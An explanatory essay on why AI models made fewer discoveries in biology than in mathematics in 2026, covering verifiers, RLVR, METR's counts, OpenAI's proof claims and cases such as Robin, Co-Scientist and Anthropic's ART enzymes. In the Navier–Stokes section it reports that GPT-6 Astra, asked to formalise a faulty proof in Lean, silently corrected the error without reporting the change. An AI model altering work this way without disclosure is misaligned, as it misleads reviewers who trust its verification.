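# Why AI has made fewer discoveries in biology and open-ended science than in mathematics

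## What the dispute is about

In 2026, general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason about almost any subject, settled several long-standing problems in mathematics and found many software vulnerabilities. Their findings in biology and the other experimental sciences were fewer, smaller and harder to confirm. Researchers disagree about why, and each explanation implies a different forecast of when, or whether, these models will advance medicine as they are advancing mathematics.

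Two results show the contrast. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture goes back to 1939 and concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, then another polynomial map undoes the first. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 did work that led to a counterexample in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao writes it out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With u = 1 + xy, it is

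F(x, y, z) = ( u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),  y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Checking it takes two steps. Multiplying out the determinant gives −2 at every point. Substituting numbers shows that F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so F has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three places. The substitution is easy to do by hand. Finding the map was much harder, since over a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once, and Tao thought brute force very unlikely to locate it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the argument with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement. Several independent mathematicians have also confirmed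 the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The other result concerns dry age-related macular degeneration, which ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) describes as the leading cause of blindness in the developed world. Robin, a system of cooperating AI agents built on language models, proposed treating it with ripasudil, a drug that doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. According to *Robin* (2025), drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK should help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, engulf and clear more waste. In tests on cells in a dish, ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tried. When the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, a year after the preprint, the treatment still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials, as Nature Asia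 notes. Trials of a drug against a slowly advancing disease take years and can still fail in their final stages.

A *verifier* is any procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is right, such as Isabelle for a formal proof, a cell assay or clinical trial for a drug, or an expert reader for an argument in prose. A *cheap verifier* is fast, inexpensive, reliable and usable on many candidates at once. Isabelle meets these conditions, but a clinical trial, though reliable, is too slow and expensive. A cell assay can screen many compounds in reasonable time, but it may pass a drug that does nothing for patients. A wrong candidate that a verifier accepts is a *false positive*. How hard an answer is to check has little to do with how hard it was to come up with. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, with a novel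 diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *Open-ended science* is research that does not fix its question, method or standard of success in advance. For example, a group investigating why retinas degenerate has to decide which cells to study, what to measure and what would count as an explanation. With the Jacobian conjecture, the question and what would count as an answer were already fixed. Much mathematical research is exploratory too, as *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) observes, so this distinction does not neatly separate mathematics from biology.

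### How a verifier changes a model

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding it when a verifier accepts its answer to a problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name, applied the method on a small scale to a language model that had already learned from text and from examples of preferred answers.

The model receives a problem, such as a school math word problem, and writes out some reasoning and an answer. A short program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 10 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the kind of text that earned the reward more probable, and the cycle repeats. The training set held about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 school problems, 7,500 harder competition problems, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint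 that a program can check.

In symbols, the training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL,

where v(x, y) is the reward for answer y to problem x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The price is there for a reason. When the researchers lowered β, the model drifted further and its average score across a wide range of tests usually fell. On the three kinds of task they trained for, scores on unseen test problems rose every time, but a better average across all tests did not always follow.

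In this version of the method, the program checks only the final answer, so a muddled argument that ends in the right number gets the same score as a sound one. The program also needs an answer key, so somebody must already have solved every problem in the set. A proof checker needs no key, because it works just as well on a proof that nobody has seen before.

Estimates of how much of a frontier model's ability comes from RLVR are partly guesswork. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the RLVR stage of *Tulu 3* as a small-scale precursor of today's reasoning models, and adds that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

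Verifiers also matter after training. In *run-time search*, a trained model produces many candidate solutions to one problem and keeps those that a verifier accepts, without any change to its weights. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses guess-and-check on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The method need not work on other problems, since the only aim is to solve this one. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts can be very useful here if a thousand checks take little time and money, but it is useless if each check is a clinical trial.

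The verifier in such a search does not have to be formal. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini. One component drafts a proof, a second checks it for errors and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves the proof or the attempts run out. The verifier is also a language model, and it makes mistakes. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems. Human experts judged a little over 82% of those solutions correct, and the verifier had wrongly approved the rest.

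### Patel's question

A form of the dispute predates the mathematical results of 2026. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Questions about the Future of AI*, asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would keep noticing that one fact combined with another implies something new. He had first put the question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, more than a year before. An earlier wording, which the economist Tyler Cowen discussed in *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) on his blog Marginal Revolution, gave the medical example of finding a cure by noticing that two different things cause the same symptom.

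Patel received several answers. Cowen had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure. The writer Scott Alexander pointed out that humans also miss what follows from things they know. Few people notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the city until somebody tells them. A mind makes such a link only when it attends to both ideas at once, and there are far too many pairs to go through. Patel replied that humans have still found many such links, with much less knowledge. Another correspondent doubted that well-read people had left anything easy to find. Patel thought this implausible because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of facts. A thousand facts make about half a million pairs, and ten thousand make about fifty million. He tentatively suggested that creativity is essentially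 the ability to learn a lot from a little, which the models lacked.

These answers all treat discovery as a matter of noticing connections between facts, and none mentions checking whether the connections are real. But if pairs of facts multiply that fast, so do the pairs that suggest a connection where there is none, and someone has to tell the real connections from the false ones. Elsewhere in the same list, Patel asked whether reinforcement learning could work where no verifier exists, but didn't relate that question to the puzzle about discovery.

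AI results in mathematics have since made Patel's original question out of date. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a machine-checked proof. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an analysis by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, quotes Patel's words as a view from "just last year". The narrower and, if anything, odder question that remains is why AI discoveries came first in mathematics, when the example that came to Patel's mind was medical.

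### What needs explaining

The dispute is about why general-purpose models have made fewer discoveries in biology and open-ended science than in mathematics. METR counts any advance in the state of public knowledge as a discovery, including new inventions, which is a serviceable definition. It would also admit AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, and if such specialised systems counted, biology would not appear to lag at all. This comparison leaves them out because a system built for one scientific task reveals little about why a general-purpose model does well in one subject and poorly in another. It includes Robin and Aletheia because each is built around a general-purpose model, with added tools and a routine.

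It is less clear what would make a discovery in biology comparable to one in mathematics. Feng and colleagues propose rating AI-assisted results separately for significance and autonomy. The significance scale runs from negligible novelty through minor novelty, publishable research and major advance to landmark breakthrough. The autonomy scale runs from primarily human work through collaboration to work that is essentially the model's own. They judge their own results strictly. They claim no major advance among Aletheia's autonomous results, and they left out one supposedly open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős after it turned out to be nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

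Their significance scale combines novelty and importance, and Robin's proposal shows why one might want to rate them separately. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration. *Robin* claims the first proposal to use them for the dry form based on their effect on waste clearance, which is a modest novelty. The proposal would be very important if the drug works. The Jacobian counterexample is highly novel, but any uses it has outside mathematics are a long way off.

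Independence from human guidance is even harder to judge. Many discoveries are reported as coming from a generic prompt, but METR warns that expertise can be hidden in the choice of problem, the training and the verification of the answer. Alpöge's announcement credits another person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. A proof checker cannot determine how much humans contributed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, states that a checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions, while novelty, significance and the human contribution each need separate evidence.

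The way discoveries are measured can change the size of the gap and even which field is ahead. Mathematics is far ahead in the number of new, correct results that models reached with little help. If the measure is importance to people outside the field, one repurposed drug that saved patients' sight might outweigh many theorems, but nobody will know whether the drug works until the trials are over. Ranking discoveries by how independently models made them puts biology at a disadvantage because people have to handle the cells, which has little to do with the models' intelligence.

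There are four competing explanations. The first is that biology is behind but not stalled, and that systems such as Co-Scientist, which Google DeepMind (2026) built on Gemini to generate and refine hypotheses, are starting to narrow the gap. The second is that biology and open-ended science lack easy ways to check answers, which is where models improve and search works. The third is that the models themselves are the problem. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks they mostly fill in the space between known facts, whereas breakthroughs come from asking new questions. The fourth is that experiments, data and institutions determine how fast discoveries are made. ITIF accordingly argues that systems like Robin will deliver benefits only if policy supports the data, infrastructure, regulation and incentives they need. All four explanations could be partly true, and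 most of the dispute is about how much each one matters.

Some people would deny that there is a stall to explain. FutureHouse (2025), the organisation behind Robin, announced the ripasudil work in May 2025 as the system's first discovery, only weeks after Patel published his list. The work even has the form he asked for, since the *Robin* paper describes the system as combining insights already in the literature. A sceptic can answer that a promising assay result gives a hypothesis only some support, and that most such hypotheses fail in patients.

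There is also no good count of AI discoveries across fields. METR tracks software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithm optimisation, but no experimental science. It notes that biologists, chemists and physicists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively, and that where a single number exists, the results are usually easy to check. Whether or not hard-to-check results slow discovery in biology, they make its rate hard to measure. It can therefore be difficult to tell whether a field has made few discoveries or nobody has managed to count them.

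## Where AI has sped up discovery and where it has not

In August 2026 METR checked whether AI was speeding up research by looking for accelerations in every public series of discoveries it could find. It marked January 2026 as a point where the effect might begin to show. It counted human discoveries along with AI ones, since AI could speed up discovery either by replacing researchers or by helping them. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and those in mathematics somewhat, while the optimisation of algorithms showed no clear acceleration. These findings are rough, because AI agents collected and analysed all the data and METR expects that mistakes survived its audit. The data also exclude discoveries that AI companies have kept private.

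### Vulnerabilities, theorems and faster programs

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. The table below shows METR's counts for four developers, with the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year in the fourth column.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly rate, 2026 against 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 (24 June) | about 8 times | 15 |
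| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) | about 11 times | 18, perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 (4 August) | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | about 2.5 times | 26 |

AI accounts for much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities in cURL and OpenSSL, but AI credits explain little of the rise in Firefox and Microsoft's products. Firefox had 132 more vulnerabilities in seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and only 37 of the 2026 total carry an AI credit. People who find vulnerabilities with AI may not mention it, or, as METR suggests, fear may have led companies to spend more on searching by ordinary means.

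Many of the new finds are also minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws were rated Low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm Vulncheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw years after it becomes public, so the second figure may still rise.

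For mathematics, METR used existing lists of open problems. In 2026, AI had helped settle all or part of three problems on the best-known lists by August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, and the other two came from a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Liam Price and the model GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of these, and OpenAI's Astra settled half of the other. Mathematicians had been resolving just under two of Green's problems a year since 2019, so the pace has picked up, but METR calls this weak evidence. Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems shows a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable, and METR has no good explanation for the part of the rise that came in 2024. Combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but that may only be because AI has made papers easier to write.

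METR followed seven series of optimisation results, which make a program or method faster, smaller or stronger. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. AI has made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total gain. In a similar contest with CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, the company Hiverge's AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, which isn't an unusually large step there. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013. A language model is credited in only one accepted change to Stockfish, which made the program 0.6% faster.

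The other four series record no AI contributions. They cover the compression of a fixed Wikipedia file, the speed of the commercial solver Gurobi, the best solutions to a public library of planning problems, and a mathematical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. The compression record has not improved since October 2023. New versions of Gurobi come out only once a year, so its series could still jump.

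METR found this flatness surprising because AI does well at optimisation when researchers apply it. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. The flat series also suggest that easy verification is not enough for rapid discovery. Progress was flat even though researchers can check a speed record with a stopwatch and a chess program with 20,000 games against a fixed opponent.

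### Who checked the mathematics

METR's count ends in early August 2026, before the year's largest mathematical claims. How much to trust those claims depends on who or what checked them and what the check covered.

A correct proof is not always a discovery. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems, lists a problem as "open" if he knows of no solution, and he had missed these papers.

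First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoided this difficulty by using ten research problems that leading mathematicians had solved but not yet published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten with limited supervision from its researchers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, and the company changed its estimate as experts read the proofs. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI came to think at least five were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. The organisers planned a second round with tighter controls.

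In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie the same distance apart. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, external mathematicians reviewed the proof. A later project translated it into Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle. The original was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cited a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A reader can confirm the Jacobian counterexample by substitution, so the work needed to check a result varies enormously even within mathematics.

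In August, OpenAI published ten Lean-checked results, including the first example of a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). Lean cannot detect improper citation, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 a problem, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

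On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

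OpenAI's proof deals with a fluid under an external force, which the prize problem seems to allow. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI says it proved statements C and D in the Clay Institute's formulation, and both statements allow a smooth external force. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem*, however, took the prize to require an unforced flow.

There is also doubt about whether Lean checked the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared that proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match. They illustrate the danger with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, it corrected the factors without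 reporting the change and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, although the argument on paper was still wrong.

The written and Lean proofs for Navier–Stokes also differ. One lemma in the paper states a bound on the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean statement needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also differs in both statement and proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but human referees still need to check the written proof.

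How much credit the model deserves is also disputed. OpenAI began the work after hearing rumours that other researchers had solved two Millennium problems. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related equations with the help of AI models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions in Codex, the company's coding tool, and says he got no answer (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI has denied using their data.

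On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include claimed proofs of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

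OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI caught the problems in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

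Those papers have to be checked by experts with time to read them, and there are too few. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

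In late October OpenAI announced three further results. It released the model's output for two, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would limit how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that outsiders cannot check this proof because OpenAI has given it only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

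### How many problems the models leave unsolved

Announcements of AI discoveries rarely include the failures. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems to produce the October manuscripts, and published only the results it considered significant. It published 372 groups of results, which suggests that about one problem in ten led to a published result, though a group may answer more than one problem. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too.

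Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, designed a benchmark that records failures as well as successes. It asked Bloom to choose the problems, and he picked 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026, that he considered both significant and difficult. Each of five frontier models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

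Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets, and the number of problems it had solved rose to five. Astra disproved one of these in all six attempts and proved another in all four attempts. Most of the 63 problems it never solved also got between two and five attempts, 172 in total. Success seems to depend more on the problem than on chance. Each successful run cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

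The scores probably understate what the models can do. A model that found a correct argument but could not write it in Lean within its budget would have scored nothing, and writing a proof in Lean can be a large job, as it was for the unit-distance proof. OpenAI's internal model may also be stronger than the Astra that Epoch tested. Still, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August. A frontier model of September 2026 could settle a few important open problems but would probably have failed on one a mathematician picked for it.

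### Why biology has no such series

Drawing one of METR's graphs requires deciding what counts as one discovery and when it happened, and having records that go back before AI. A vulnerability gets a dated entry in a public database, and a speed record has a number attached. Discoveries in biology are harder to count and date because few of its questions are settled on a particular day. Biologists studying why retinas degenerate, for instance, find partial answers, revise them and split the question into further ones.

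Possible substitutes all have faults. A count of new medicines would include a discovery only after years of trials, so it could not show a change that began in January 2026. A count of papers would rise if AI merely made writing easier, as may have happened in combinatorics. A count of the drug candidates that AI systems propose would measure hypotheses, most of which fail. METR looked at one broader dataset on how the unit costs of 66 technologies have fallen over time, but it ends in 2013.

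Nobody has measured whether AI has raised the rate of discovery in biology, which weakens any claim that the field has stalled. People have instead compared the most prominent results in mathematics and biology, such as the Navier–Stokes proof and ripasudil's effect on cells in a dish. That comparison strongly favours mathematics, but it would miss a large number of small AI-assisted advances in biology, if they exist.

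METR offers four candidate reasons why some fields have accelerated more than others, and each could make biology look slow:

- People may have spent more on AI in some fields. Anthropic alone announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- Some fields may be harder for language models, because of the nature of the problems, the cost of training on them or how much developers have spent on that training.
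- Companies may disclose less in some fields. METR has AI companies' own algorithms in mind, but a drug company also has reason to keep a promising compound secret.
- Poor data may flatten an acceleration that is really there.

Easy verification belongs mainly under the second reason, since it lowers the cost of training. It may also affect the fourth, since it makes results easier to count. Some evidence for its importance comes from software. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks.

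METR's three groups of series cannot show how much verifiers matter, because they include no field where checking an answer takes years. Answers in all three are fairly easy to check, at least compared with running a clinical trial, yet their rates of discovery still diverged. Something other than the difficulty of checking must explain the differences among them, and the same factor could also affect biology.

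## The view that biology is behind but not stalled

There is no count of AI discoveries in biology, so people who think the models are catching up there have to argue from individual results. The main proponents are the companies that build the models, and they accept that mathematics came first. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) concedes that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly, but adds that models are "beginning to hasten progress in experimental fields". A month later Dario Amodei went further, saying that AI-powered biology was on an "exponential trend", according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Demis Hassabis, who started Google DeepMind, has said that AI could one day help cure all diseases.

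AI may lag in biology partly because general-purpose systems were introduced there recently. Google DeepMind, known in biology for its specialised systems, released the general-purpose Co-Scientist only in May 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Anthropic formed its biology research group that spring. Most outside scientists have also lacked access to the best models. In August, Anthropic was still blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. Claude Fable 5 helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, but the public could not use it to design a protein. Such restrictions could slow biology even if its results were as easy to check as mathematical proofs.

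Biology was also slow long before anyone tried to automate it. A faulty form of the protein KRAS can drive cancer by keeping a growth signal switched on. The first drug aimed directly at it won approval in 2021, nearly forty years after researchers had identified the target, as the microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra recalls in Hindustan Times. By that standard, biology would be barely behind if its first AI results came a year or two after those in mathematics.

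*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, lists drug candidates, protein designs, gene-editing experiments and hypotheses about mechanisms that came from AI systems and held up in the laboratory. If biology is behind but not stalled, its early results might be small, but they should be real, new and at least partly the models' own work. Three prominent cases from 2026 meet that description to different degrees.

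### Robin's two drug candidates

Researchers chose dry macular degeneration and asked Robin for possible treatments. Robin reviewed 551 papers in half an hour and settled on improving the clearance of waste in the retina. People then tested several of the drugs it suggested. Ripasudil and one other drug improved clearance in cells, and Robin analysed the results and recommended what to do next, according to Hindustan Times.

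Robin therefore did much of the reading and reasoning, while people did all the work with cells. Their experiments did not show that either drug would preserve anyone's sight. It is also hard to tell how good Robin's suggestions were. Two of its several candidates succeeded, but a retina specialist with the same number of tries might have done as well, particularly since other researchers had already suggested this class of drug for the wet form of the disease.

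The gain in speed is easier to believe. Mahapatra also cites Biomni, an AI research assistant that analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour. Its developers estimated that a person would need about 60 hours for a similar task. Saving that much time is useful, though it isn't a discovery. Biomni also designed the DNA pieces and laboratory steps for a gene-cloning experiment, which scientists then carried out successfully.

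### Co-Scientist and the MYC protein

In September *Nature* published a feature by the journalist Elie Dolgin on systems like Co-Scientist, which runs several copies of Gemini. Infobae retells an episode from the feature that took place at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

MYC is a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers, and researchers have tried for decades to attack it without success. On a Tuesday in July, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, asked Co-Scientist about it. By the next morning, Co-Scientist had read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. The remaining strategy was to stick together the clusters of proteins that activate the MYC gene until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Dewpoint Therapeutics, which the head of Pertl's laboratory co-founded, wants to dissolve such clusters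 instead. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said the group had never thought of anything like Co-Scientist's proposal.

Before the run, Pertl and Overholt had spent almost an hour correcting the system. It had mistaken the protein clusters, which were the target, for the drug. It had also assumed that the clusters always activate genes, though some suppress them. Only someone who knew cancer biology well could have made these corrections. Without them, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that does not exist.

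Some weeks later Pertl ran the same request again, this time with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate. Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

This second result doesn't necessarily count against Co-Scientist. Many researchers have worked on MYC without success, and there may be no strategy that one student could test in a few years. If so, Co-Scientist was right to return nothing. But the second result makes the first less valuable to Pertl, who would have had to do the experiments.

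Infobae's account mentions no laboratory test of the idea, so it is unclear whether gluing the clusters together would work. The other 107 strategies may not have been bad either, because Co-Scientist rejected them without an experiment. Anton Sinitskiy, a computational chemist at Northeastern University, sees validation as the bottleneck, since a machine can propose anything but testing is still slow. Vivek Natarajan, who helped build Co-Scientist at Google, describes it as a collaborator. That seems about right for the MYC case, in which it offered a group of experts an idea they had missed but needed them to explain the question.

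### Anthropic's reverse transcriptases

In February 2026 Anthropic similarly said it wanted its agents to take over slow analysis and coordination in biology so that people could make the discoveries, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). By September the company was claiming that Claude had made a discovery autonomously.

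The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, whereas cells usually copy DNA into RNA. Biologists already knew that some bacteria use these enzymes to defend against viruses. They also knew of another bacterial defence, CRISPR, in which short stretches of DNA sit between regularly spaced repeats. The cell copies these stretches into short RNAs, which guide a protein to cut matching viral DNA. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeating sequence and much later turned it into a gene-editing tool.

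Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes. They narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20, and wrote detailed reports on the final 20. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

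The instructions told the agents to look for unfamiliar genes beside the enzymes but did not mention repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA just before an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noted a "spectacular" array of repeats, possibly like CRISPR. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and the literature, and filed a report for people to review.

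Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic consider noticing the oddity the important part. The usual programs for searching genetic databases look only for features that somebody specified in advance, so they miss any other oddities. An expert reading the sequences can spot these, but the databases double in size every four years and experts cannot keep up.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and between 3 and 21 evenly spaced repeats. Its likeness to CRISPR is limited, because it has none of the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

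Human scientists at Anthropic then synthesised the system in the company's laboratory and confirmed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Follow-up analysis of older published measurements showed that these RNAs can make up as much as 8% of the RNA from one phage's DNA fifteen minutes after the phage infects a cell. They probably have a function, since the virus makes so much of them, but nobody yet knows what it is. As of September, Anthropic had not even shown that the enzyme was active.

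That gap has since partly closed. On 18 November, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) announced that Ginkgo Cloud Lab had tested the predicted enzymes and found reverse transcriptase activity in several of them. The blog's author works at Ginkgo and was advertising that anyone could order the same tests from its catalogue for $14,000. Even so, an outside laboratory tested and confirmed a specific prediction within two months.

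The test did not show what ART does for the virus. In the 28 October update to its announcement, Anthropic still called the function unknown. Amodei had written in September that ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports. No published experiment has shown ART editing anything.

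### Who found the system first

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had found the same enzymes in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had been studying them for four years. He says his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he also says they used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI tracked down. The work was unpublished, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

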